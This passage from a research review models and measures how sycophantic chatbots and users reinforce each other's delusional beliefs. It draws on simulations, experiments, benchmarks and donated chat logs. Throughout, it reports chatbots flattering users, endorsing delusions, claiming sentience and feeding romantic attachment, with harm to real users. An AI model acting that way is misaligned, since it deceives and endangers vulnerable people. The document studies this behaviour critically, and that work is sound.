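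The paper also compares the chatbot to a prosecutor in the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor who chooses which investigations to run can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses them.

Real people who suspect flattery may not respond as she does. Brooks came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who became convinced that he was trapped in a false universe, but both continued to spiral. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy trusted the chatbot less, while others welcomed it. For the second group, detection would not change b.

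### Passing the belief on

Konigsberg found delusion rates below 0.2 percent among informed users at every value of π. His shorter conversations and stricter count may explain why this looks like a stronger result than the original one. His conversations lasted 50 rounds instead of 100, and he counted users only if they were 99 percent sure at the end, whereas Chandra and colleagues counted anyone who ever reached that level of certainty. He also ran only 800 to 1,500 conversations with informed users at each setting, too few to measure a rate of a fraction of a percent.

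Konigsberg is mainly interested in what happens after the chatbot conversation, when the user talks for ten rounds to a friend who takes her reports at face value. At π = 0.8, the friend's average belief in the true answer ends up 9.8 percentage points lower than if the chatbot had been impartial. When the user is informed, the gap is still 9.4 points. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but does little for the people she talks to, because her moderate views carry a bias that her friend can't detect.

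A simpler explanation is that the user has nothing to pass on. With an impartial chatbot, she would have learned that vaccines are safe and told her friend. An informed user who detects a very sycophantic chatbot stays near 50 percent. If the friend also starts at 50 percent, the friend stays there on average, and this difference from the impartial case counts as contagion under Konigsberg's measure. The friend's failure to detect a bias can't explain the result, since friends in this model never discount anything they hear. Konigsberg found no clear contagion when the user was informed and the chatbot factual, as expected if the gap is mostly missing information, because such a user can still learn the truth from the chatbot.

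### Claims that spiralling is guaranteed

Some public accounts present these probabilities as certainties. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed", however sceptical the user is at first. HRExaminer's *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall* reports that it happened "in every single model run".

Even in the worst case, where a naive user talks to a chatbot that always panders, she reaches false certainty in only about half of the runs and becomes certain of the truth in the other half. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger prior belief in the truth lowers the spiral rate throughout. The random-walk calculation for π = 0.5 gives a naive user who starts out 77 percent sure of the truth about a 4 percent chance of ever reaching false certainty, compared with 31 percent for one who starts undecided.

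HRExaminer also writes that restricting the chatbot to facts and warning the user both failed. In the simulations, each measure reduced the spiral rate, but not to the level seen with an impartial chatbot.

### When the data come from the user's own hypothesis

A chatbot can mislead without choosing the most flattering reply available. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* considers a chatbot that gives users typical examples of what they would see if they were right. Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples make each user more certain but leave the average belief of many users unchanged.

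The user holds a belief p(h) over several hypotheses. She voices one of them, h*, with the probability she gives it, and the chatbot draws an example d from p(d|h*). Over many users, the example d therefore appears with probability

P(d) = Σ p(d|h*)p(h*), summed over h*.

The user treats d as independent evidence about the world, so Bayes' rule changes her belief in h from p(h) to p(d|h)p(h)/P(d). The denominator is the same sum, because she also calculates the probability of seeing d by averaging over her hypotheses. Her average new belief in h is this expression multiplied by P(d) and summed over all possible examples. P(d) cancels and the probabilities p(d|h) add up to 1, which leaves p(h), her original belief. The same argument applies to each later round.

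A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe receives a favourable example with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, which raises her confidence to 77.8 percent. With probability 0.46 she receives an unfavourable one, which lowers it to 60.9 percent, so her average confidence afterwards is still 70 percent.

To show that an individual user becomes certain, Batista and Griffiths treat the examples she receives as repeated draws from one hypothesis. Evidence for that hypothesis then accumulates, as evidence for the truth would with an unbiased source. In their set-up she may state a different hypothesis each round, but the result is the same, because any whole sequence of examples is as likely as it would be if the chatbot had drawn one hypothesis from her initial belief and kept to it. The probability that she ends up certain of a given hypothesis therefore equals the probability she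 gave it at the start. The examples alone could never make her suspicious, because they look just as they would if an honest source were describing a world in which her final belief was true.

With the vaccine likelihoods, the mean drift in log-odds is 0.081·tanh(x/2), which is exactly the sycophantic term from the earlier formula with π = 0.2. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot therefore behaves like one that panders in a fifth of its replies and decides the rest by coin toss. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a chatbot with π = 0.2 panders equally often, but its other replies are honest. An undecided naive user has at most a 9 percent chance of becoming 99 percent sure of the false answer when the other replies are honest, and about a 50 percent chance when they are decided by coin toss. The loop is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from outside information.

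Average belief can stay constant while log-odds drift outwards. From 70 percent, a step up adds 7.8 points and a step down removes 9.1, but steps up occur in 54 percent of rounds, which exactly offsets the difference. A chatbot that always panders agrees with the 70 percent user in 70 percent of rounds instead of 54, which raises the average to 72.7 percent after one reply. It therefore amplifies whatever a population already leans towards. Among naive users who start at 60 percent, about 74 percent end up certain of the favoured answer, compared with exactly 60 percent with Batista and Griffiths's chatbot. Batista and Griffiths also tested their prediction in an experiment with 557 people.

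### Sycophancy that adapts to the user

All of these simulations keep π fixed during a conversation. Gallacher's *When Conformity Becomes Structural* (2026), which models adaptive sycophancy, lets it vary. Ghosh and colleagues describe this model as extending Chandra and colleagues' idea with a coupled feedback loop. They object that both papers rely on heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how users move from doubt to delusion.

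The drift formula can illustrate what adaptation could change, though this example doesn't use Gallacher's equations. Suppose a chatbot panders in 10 percent of its replies to an undecided user and in 30 percent to one who is convinced and pleased with it. If π stayed fixed at 0.1, a user who was sure of the false answer would drift back towards the truth at 0.032 a round. With the adaptive chatbot, she would drift further from the truth at 0.065 a round, because π would have risen to 0.3, above the threshold of 1/6. If this chatbot's sycophancy were measured only at the start of conversations, it would appear to be safely below the threshold.

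## Experiments that measure one side of the loop

The simulated user in the last section follows Bayes' rule by design. We need experiments to learn how far real people move after an agreeable reply and how far real chatbots follow a user. Nearly all of these experiments hold one side of the conversation fixed. Some researchers control the chatbot and observe the person, which gives evidence about b. Others control the user's messages and observe the chatbot, which gives evidence about c and d.

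### From the chatbot to the user

Batista and Griffiths followed up their proof about self-confirming examples with a number puzzle. Each of 557 online participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A tempting first guess, "numbers that go up by two", fits the sequence but is too narrow. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received a new sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. They therefore saw two of the chatbot's sequences between their first and last ratings.

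Each of the five groups used a different version of the chatbot. The table gives the results for four of them. The fifth version flattered participants without any instruction about sequences, and 11.8 percent of its group found the rule.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
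| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm guesses. The random list did not depend on the guess, so in that group c was zero and there was no loop. Most of the 62-point gap between the first row and the last probably comes from outside information rather than from the loop. Random even numbers soon refute "go up by two", and people become less confident when a favourite guess is refuted. The two groups therefore differ in u as well as in c.

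The rise of 5.4 points is closer to the effect of validation alone, but it gives only an uncertain estimate of b. No group rated its guess three times without seeing new sequences, so some of the rise may come from repeating the rating. Participants who changed their guess between rounds were rating a different belief at the end. In the random group, 16.1 percent never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8 percent of the group that received confirming examples. This difference could distort the comparison in either direction.

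Even a clean estimate of 5.4 points would not give b in log-odds without a starting level, because the same rise is 0.23 log-odds for someone who begins at 60 percent and 0.83 for someone who begins at 90 percent.

The puzzle has low stakes, and participants have no prior opinion about it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied opinions that people already held. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants and covered four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated their position on an issue such as gun control, and how certain they were, before being randomly assigned a chatbot. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, so b is above zero for established beliefs too.

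PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that participants also tended not to notice the sycophancy, and that the researchers warn of people's "blindness" to it. This makes the participants more like the naive user in the simulations than the informed one.

The largest measured effects are on how people judge their own side of a dispute. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online crowd had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the crowd. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves more "in the right", by 2.07 scale points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other (about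 62 and 43 percent). In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic version, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, raised the rating by 1.03 points (25 percent).

At least in the first two experiments, these differences overstate the effect of agreement alone, because the comparison group read a reply that took the other side. The gap therefore combines the effects of praise and criticism. The experiments do support the models' simplification of describing a reply only by y, which measures whether it endorses the user's conduct. That endorsement changed the ratings, while a warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. The ratings also shifted more among people who saw the adviser as more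 objective, so b depends on the user's view of the source.

Eight turns of live chat had a smaller effect than a single written reply, but this is not evidence against accumulation. People know far more about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones, and may well be harder to move on them. Detecting accumulation requires measuring the same person's belief repeatedly while the replies keep coming. Cheng and colleagues compared groups after one reply or one conversation, and Rathje and colleagues measured the effect of one brief conversation. The number puzzle had repeated rounds, but only three.

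*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) used many more rounds, mostly with AI systems that weren't chatbots. In the main design, an algorithm learned from people's slightly biased judgements and exaggerated the bias. New participants who repeatedly saw the algorithm's answers then became more biased. This is good evidence that influence can build up over many exchanges. But the bias passed from one group to another and did not return to the people who taught the algorithm. The design is therefore more like the lock-in models, where a system learns from a population, than like one user's conversation.

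### From the user to the chatbot, and from the chatbot to itself

Tests of chatbots are cheaper to run, since a program can play the user. The best known is *Spiral-Bench*, by the AI researcher Sam Paech (2025). In it, a language model called Kimi K2 plays a suggestible, curious person in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model then marks each of the tested chatbot's replies for risky behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as pushing back. The first published scores, where higher means safer, ranged from 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 to more than 86 for GPT-5 and o3, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

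A score like this measures how much validation the chatbot gives to one kind of user. It doesn't estimate c, which is how much validation changes when the user's conviction does. A chatbot that told everyone they were brilliant, whatever they said, would score badly but have a c of zero. Its praise would be a constant term in the equations, like u, and there would be no loop. Estimating c requires comparing at least two users who differ only in conviction, as in the experiments where Dubois and colleagues reworded the same claim with more or less certainty.

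Kimi K2, the simulated user, reacts to the chatbot. If the chatbot's replies grow more extreme by turn 20, it may be following the user, following its own earlier replies, or responding to a user whom it has itself made more extreme. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) avoids the third possibility by testing eight models on 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each. But the script escalates from turn to turn, so the user's conviction still increases as the chatbot's earlier replies accumulate.

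Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, give reasons to doubt that a chatbot has one stable value of c. They used 14 of Paech's opening prompts to run 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Half took place on the public website, with research assistants copying the messages across by hand, and half through the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

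The test date mattered even more. When Paech tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same product name.

Averages over a conversation also hid how the models' behaviour changed during it. On the website, the two models referred the user to outside help about equally often. ChatGPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end. A user drifting into a delusion would meet less and less resistance from ChatGPT-4o and increasing resistance from ChatGPT-5. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours, so small differences in these results deserve little weight.

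A cleaner way to measure the effect of conversation history is to hold the latest message constant and change only what comes before it. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, did this with one long dialogue in which a researcher played a withdrawn, depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They gave five models the same test messages with none of the dialogue, after its first 50 turns, or after all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

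GPT-4o's average risk rose with more history, from 0.77 to 1.50 and then to 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, so it had less room to rise. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead challenged the user's beliefs, or expressed concern for him, more strongly after the long dialogue than with no history.

For those two chatbots, a delusional history lowers validation. The linear model can't represent this because its c and d are never negative. The evidence is thin, with one dialogue and generally one reply per combination of message, chatbot and history. But it shows that the sign of the effect depends on the chatbot, so a single "effect of conversation length" for all chatbots would be misleading.

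A longer history also contains both parties' words, so GPT-4o may have been following the man's messages, which would be a lasting effect of c, or the chatbot's earlier replies, which would be d. Those replies came from a newer ChatGPT model, GPT-5 Instant, so even following them would not quite be self-consistency. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the user's messages and replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* instead separates them statistically, in its model of real chat logs.

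The chatbot's assumptions about the user may be another source of persistence. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state these assumptions at each turn of Spiral-Bench conversations. In every model tested, the assumption that the user wanted emotional support or companionship strengthened steadily over the 20 turns. So did the assumption that the user had information the model lacked, which is a reason for the model to defer to the user.

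In the most recent comparison of models, published in August 2026, Moore and colleagues replayed conversations with different models. The share of replies that endorsed a delusion was 1.2 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.3 percent for Grok 4.20. It was 36.7 percent for GPT-4o, the model used in most of the original conversations. Newer models were not reliably safer, since both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Developers have released newer models since the comparison.

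These figures are also levels of validation, not values of c. The study deliberately breaks the loop by keeping the new reply out of the later conversation and always using the user's original next message. In the same study, a further 100 messages of history raised expressions of friendship, romance and special connection by about 6 points, but had no clear effect on flattery. A single d for everything the chatbot does would average these different effects together.

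These experiments largely leave out stored memory. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, and Moore and colleagues replayed histories without a memory system. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the old conversations, 50.3 percent of its replies showed some delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2 percent of the original replies. Memory in the original product could explain some of the gap, as could the choice of conversations, because the researchers had picked stretches where the original replies were at their worst.

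### A language model in both roles

The simulations by Dohnány and colleagues are among the few studies to estimate influence in both directions at once. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user whose initial paranoia varied between conversations, and who always began by complaining that his team hadn't invited him to lunch. Another copy played the chatbot and was told to respond in one of six styles, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Each of the 300 conversations lasted ten turns, and a third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

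The researchers then measured how well each side's paranoia predicted the other's next message, controlling for each side's previous level, the pairing of personas and the position in the conversation. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. These correspond to b and c, and both are clearly above zero, so the simulated conversations contained a loop.

That falls short of showing runaway growth. The product of the two coefficients is 0.168, but whether L exceeds 1 also depends on persistence. If the persistence terms a and d were equal, both would have to be above 0.59 for L to exceed 1 (this calculation is not in the paper).

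The 0.374 also measures how GPT-4o-mini responds to encouragement when it plays a paranoid man. A real person might be far more or less suggestible, and would remember what the team is really like. The 0.450 is an average over chatbots instructed to behave in six different ways, so it doesn't measure how responsive GPT-4o-mini is in ordinary use. And because the same model played the user and the chatbot and graded both, some of the apparent influence could reflect habits of wording shared across all three roles.

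### Why b and c from different studies can't be multiplied

The product 0.168 is at least meaningful, because both coefficients come from the same conversations and the units of validation cancel. If the researchers had rated the chatbot on a scale with twice as many points, b would have halved and c would have doubled, leaving the product unchanged.

When b comes from one study and c from another, the units of validation don't cancel in their product unless both studies use the same scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one experiment conviction rises by 0.3 log-odds for each point of validation on a scale from 0 to 10. In another, validation rises by 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 for each unit of log-odds. Multiplying the published figures gives 0.15, and with a and d at 0.5, L would be 0.6. But a point on the shorter scale is worth 3.3 points on the longer one, so the first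 figure should be 1.0. The correct product is 0.5, which makes L equal to 2, so the loop is runaway rather than stable.

A conversion fixes the problem in this example, but the real studies provide no suitable measurements to convert. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of reply without grading the degree of validation. Nicholls and colleagues rated risk, which mixes endorsement with advice and claims of consciousness, and they varied the length of the conversation history without measuring anyone's conviction.

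The length of a conversation causes a similar problem. In the model, b is the effect of one reply, but an experiment with a long conversation measures the combined effect of many replies, less whatever has faded. Suppose eight equally warm replies raise conviction by 1 in total. Each reply contributed 0.50 if a is 0.5, but only 0.18 if a is 0.9. The experimenter can't tell which without measuring belief during the conversation.

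Averages can mislead even when the units match, because the people with a large b may also be the people who draw a large c from the chatbot. Suppose b and c are both 0.2 for half of users and both 0.8 for the other half, with a and d at 0.5 for everyone. Then L is 0.16 for the first half and 2.56 for the second, but calculating it from the average b and average c gives exactly 1. The existing studies would be especially likely to miss a link between b and c, since estimates of b come mostly from ordinary adults in online panels, while the most realistic tests of chatbots use the histories of 18 people who came to harm.

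### A closed-loop experiment on a harmless belief

Measuring L directly, in one group of people whose loop is intact, would be better. None of the published studies described here does this, but such an experiment would not be difficult to design and could use a harmless belief.

Participants could judge whether the same obscure painter made two landscapes, a question whose answer the experimenter knows and participants have no reason to care about. In each round, the participant looks at a new pair of details, which on balance favour neither answer, and states how confident they are as odds, from even to 1,000 to 1. Odds are better than ordinary ratings for measuring strong beliefs, which crowd together near 100 percent and become hard to tell apart. The chatbot sees the stated odds and replies.

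In the first group, the chatbot receives the participant's own odds. In the second, it receives the odds of a stranger from the first group at the same round, and nothing the participant has said. Both groups therefore get equally warm replies on average, but the replies respond to the participant only in the first group, so the second group has the chatbot's influence without the loop.

At the fifth round, a coin toss decides whether each participant sees a detail that slightly favours one painter or slightly favours two. The experimenter then tracks the difference in conviction between people who got the one nudge and people who got the other, and adds it up over all later rounds. In the linear model this total is proportional to 1/(1 − a) without the loop and to 1/((1 − a)(1 − L)) with it. Everything except L cancels when one is divided by the other:

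L = 1 − (total without the loop) / (total with the loop).

If the totals were 2 and 5, L would be 0.6. The experimenter doesn't need a scale for validation or separate estimates of b, c or d. If the difference between the nudges grew from round to round in the first group, the formula would no longer apply, but the growth would show that L is above 1.

The estimate of L depends on the number of rounds measured. In the earlier example, with a and d at 0.5 and b and c at 0.4, L is 0.64, but adding up 20 rounds would give an estimate of 0.60 because the nudge would not yet have faded completely. A loop with L closer to 1 would need many more rounds.

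The experiment would also need about 2,600 participants, or about 650 in each of the four combinations of group and nudge, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loop that changed the effect of the nudge by 5 points. This standard calculation assumes that changes in confidence vary as much as they did in the ordinary-chatbot group of the number puzzle, where their standard deviation was 22.7 points. The sample of Cheng and colleagues was not much smaller.

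An ethics board would still want safeguards. The researchers should exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, tell participants beforehand that the chatbot may be wrong or agree too easily, and keep it from claiming certainty. They should reveal the painter at the end and ask participants again a day later to check that the belief is gone.

Compared with a belief that one has made a great discovery, a belief about two landscapes will probably fade faster and draw objections from fewer friends, so the L from this experiment would not apply to someone like Allan Brooks. A test of the theory could still carry over. If the researchers repeated the experiment with a chatbot half as responsive to the user's odds, L should fall by half.

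## What real conversation logs show about influence in each direction

No ethics board would let researchers cultivate a serious delusion, so closed-loop experiments have to use harmless beliefs, such as ones about landscapes. Some people who have been through a delusional spiral kept their chat transcripts. These logs record the intact loop acting on beliefs the users really held, but nobody controlled either side of the conversation.

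### The donated logs

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected logs from 19 people, or their families, who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Some participants answered an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, or through journalists who had investigated their stories.

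The 4,761 conversations have a median length of 14 messages, and the longest has 5,067. One participant accounts for 31 percent of all messages and two for 48 percent. Five participants gave only one conversation each. Ten participants mainly used GPT-4o and one mainly used GPT-5. The files from the other eight don't identify the model.

Even with a full export, the analyzed data can leave out parts of a conversation. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which branches whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different answer. The researchers had to keep a single branch, normally the one the user ended on. If the bookkeeper rejected two lukewarm replies and carried on from an enthusiastic third, the data include only the third and overstate how enthusiastic the chatbot's replies were. The researchers also removed instructions and background text that the user doesn't see but that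 can influence a reply.

### Marking delusional messages

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message along with the three before it and scored it for 28 behaviours. The study of influence, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, uses one of these labels, endorsement, on 390,447 messages. A message gets the label if it asserts, as a genuine belief, something impossible or extremely implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypotheticals don't count. Averaged across participants, 29.4 percent of chatbot replies and 15.5 percent of user messages have the label.

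To check the labels, three people rated 20 messages for each behaviour. The majority agreed with the model on 9 of the 12 chatbot messages and 8 of the 12 user messages that it had labelled as delusional. With so few messages, the true rate of agreement for user messages could be anywhere from about 39 to 86 percent (a standard 95 percent interval, not given in the paper). The model also detected 9 of the 11 chatbot messages and 8 of the 10 user messages that the raters considered delusional. These detection rates are probably overstated, because half of each sample consisted of messages the model had already flagged, leaving fewer unflagged messages in which raters could find ones it had missed. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

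Moore and colleagues also found markers of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' replies, or more than 80 percent according to their introduction. The category is broad and includes summarising what the user has said, as a good therapist might. The raters confirmed only 4 of 13 messages labelled as giving the user "grand significance". Like the benchmark scores, the percentage of sycophantic replies measures the level of validation, not the chatbot's responsiveness, c.

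The chatbot's behavior after a particular kind of message is closer to c. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But "usual" is an average over every participant and topic, and romantic messages tend to occur in romantic conversations, where the chatbot may already have been expressing romantic interest. To separate a response to the user's message from a continuation of the earlier conversation, a model has to account for what both sides wrote before it.

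### Four pathways

Mehta and colleagues built such a model. It predicts whether each message will have the endorsement label, using one equation for each speaker:

log-odds of a delusional user message = α_H + β_CH·z_CH + β_HH·z_HH

log-odds of a delusional reply = α_C + β_HC·z_HC + β_CC·z_CC

In each pathway's name, H stands for the human and C for the chatbot, and the source of the influence comes first, so CH is the pathway from chatbot to user. The four pathways correspond to a (HH), b (CH), c (HC) and d (CC). These log-odds describe how likely a label is, not the user's conviction x, which nobody measured.

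Each α is a speaker's baseline, and each β is the strength of a pathway. Each z is a running total of earlier delusional messages from the source, in which older messages count for less. Before the influenced speaker's next message, the total changes by the rule

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u),

where λ is the pathway's decay rate. On the two pathways between speakers, the impulse u is the number of delusional messages that the other speaker has sent since the influenced speaker's last turn, usually 0 or 1. On the two self-influence pathways, u is 1 if the speaker's own previous message was delusional and 0 if it wasn't. The decay therefore runs once per turn of the person or chatbot under influence, however many messages the other side sends in between.

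Each participant has their own baselines and strengths, which the model assumes are normally distributed around a common average. The decay rates are the same for everyone. The model resets all four totals to zero when a new conversation begins, which probably separates conversations too sharply. For example, one participant had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

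### One message through the equations

Suppose the bookkeeper opens a new conversation by saying that a hidden intelligence sends him messages through the lottery. The message gets the label, so u is 1 on the pathway from user to chatbot. This pathway has an estimated strength of 5.68 and a decay rate of 1.51.

A delusional message's influence decays once before it first affects a reply. When the chatbot replies, z is e^(−1.51) × (0 + 1), or 0.221, so the message adds 5.68 × 0.221 = 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot endorses a delusion. The table shows the effect over three replies, assuming that no other message is delusional and using an invented baseline of 10 percent for the chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion. The rest follows from the published estimates.

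| Reply | z | Added log-odds | Chance of a delusional reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.221 | 1.25 | 28% |
| Second | 0.049 | 0.28 | 13% |
| Third | 0.011 | 0.06 | 11% |

The message multiplies the odds of a delusional first reply by 3.5. The increase is large, but a single message never has the full effect of 5.68 in log-odds, which would multiply the odds by nearly 300. The effect has a half-life, ln(2)/λ, of 0.46 turns, so it is almost gone by the third reply.

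If the chatbot's first reply does endorse the messages from the lottery, the endorsement also makes both the bookkeeper's next message and the chatbot's own next reply more likely to be delusional.

### Strong at once, weak on average

Mehta and colleagues compared the pathways over whole conversations by calculating β times z at each message, which is the influence, in log-odds, that has accumulated on a pathway by that point. The last column gives the number of the influenced speaker's turns over which a high or low level of influence still predicted the later level. It covers conversations in which either side had endorsed a delusion at least three times.

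| Pathway | Average influence | Messages with influence above 0.5 | Messages with influence above 2.0 | Persists for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot (c) | 0.24 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 4 turns |
| Chatbot to user (b) | 0.38 | 30.3% | 0.8% | 9 turns |
| User to self (a) | 0.39 | 28.3% | 2.8% | 10 turns |
| Chatbot to self (d) | 1.09 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 17 turns |

The pathway with the strength of 5.68 has the lowest average because its effect is brief and users seldom set it off. One delusional user message adds a total of 1.61 (1.25 + 0.28 + 0.06 + …) over all later replies. Users endorse a delusion in 15.5 percent of their messages, and 15.5 percent of 1.61 is 0.25, close to the reported 0.24. If a user endorsed a delusion in every message, the contribution would rise from 1.25 to at most 1.61, because the effect of each message has nearly worn off when the next arrives.

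Repetition matters far more on a slow pathway. With a hypothetical half-life of five turns, constant endorsement would build up to nearly eight times the effect of a single message. The chatbot's influence on itself accumulates in this way. It also has more impulses behind it, because the chatbot endorses delusions about twice as often as the user does. By a rough calculation from the averages, this difference in frequency accounts for a factor of 1.9 in the gap between 0.24 and 1.09, and the larger total effect of each endorsement accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4.

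An average of 1.09 in log odds means the chatbot's earlier endorsements roughly triple the odds of another. The 95 percent interval, 0.77 to 1.40, doesn't overlap with those of the other three pathways, which all overlap with one another. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that the user sets spinning and that then keeps the delusion going. They recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

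The chatbot's self-influence, however, can affect the user only through b, the chatbot's influence on the user. The average b is 0.38, about the same as the user's self-influence. If b were zero, the chatbot could endorse a delusion for a thousand turns without changing the user's beliefs. The case for a feedback loop therefore depends on b, as does the study's main statistical test.

### The test against a one-way model

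The rival model has no pathway from chatbot to user, so b and the loop gain L are both zero. The chatbot can still echo the user and repeat itself.

Removing the pathway eliminates three parameters: its average strength, the variation in strength between users, and its decay rate. The likelihood-ratio statistic, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two models, is 2988.49. If the pathway were absent and the test's assumptions held, a value above about 16 would occur once in a thousand studies.

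A statistic this large leaves no doubt that the chatbot's past replies help predict the user's next message, but it doesn't mean that they help much. Divided among the users' messages, which make up about half of the total, it implies that the fuller model gives the labels that actually occurred a probability only about 0.8 percent higher on average (a figure not given in the paper). The two histories tend to rise and fall together, so when the chatbot's is missing, the user's own can probably supply much of the same information. The test also assumes that nothing else links one message to the next once the model accounts for these histories. A mood that lasts all evening would violate this assumption and could inflate the statistic.

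### The case that the chatbot only echoes

Many psychiatrists would look first to illness for an explanation. Suppose the bookkeeper is entering a manic episode. He sleeps three hours a night, everything seems significant to him, and he writes to the chatbot at four in the morning because everyone else is asleep. As the episode builds, he writes more, his messages grow stranger, and the chatbot's replies grow stranger in response. On this account, he would have become just as ill if he had written in a notebook instead, and he would have written much the same things.

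In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use may be another such sign. Delusions can also draw their content from technology. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have worked the devices of their day into their experiences for over a century, and this isn't taken as evidence that technologies such as satellites cause psychosis.

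Medical records give this account some support. Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using generative AI, so such delusions can evidently develop without a chatbot's replies. The Boston psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

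Proponents of the one-way account can also answer the complaint that a more honest chatbot would have helped. Clinicians have long known that contradicting a psychotic patient's delusion does not effectively treat it. If disagreement wouldn't have changed the user's mind, the chatbot's agreement may not have made the difference either.

The chatbot's own large numbers are also consistent with this account, which predicts an echo chamber where the chatbot follows the user closely and then repeats itself. Someone who holds this account can accept the 5.68 and the 1.09 and dispute only the 0.38. The experiments with online volunteers found that agreement makes people surer, but someone in a psychotic episode may not respond to agreement in the same way.

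Users with no earlier mental illness may still have been developing one independently of the chatbot. Among the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues coded, 32.4 percent mentioned previous mental illness and 5.9 percent mentioned psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. Every psychotic illness has a first episode, often in a person's twenties, and 61 percent of the Vanderbilt patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their twenties.

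The Vanderbilt figures are harder to reconcile with a pure echo in another way. In 64 percent of the 28 cases, the researchers classified the chatbot as an amplifier that worsened existing symptoms, and they rarely classified it as a catalyst for new ones. After GPT-4o's release in May 2024 there were 24 cases, compared with about 16 if they had been spread evenly over the study period. GPT-4o was notably sycophantic, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were also growing, and Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation.

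Sarma also allows for a middle case, in which the person would have had an episode anyway but the chatbot made it worse or brought it on sooner. In the models, this is a loop with b above zero and possibly L below one, which amplifies an outside push without runaway growth. This seems the most plausible reading of the clinical evidence, though classifying a case from medical notes means judging what would have happened without the chatbot.

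### What the order of messages can prove

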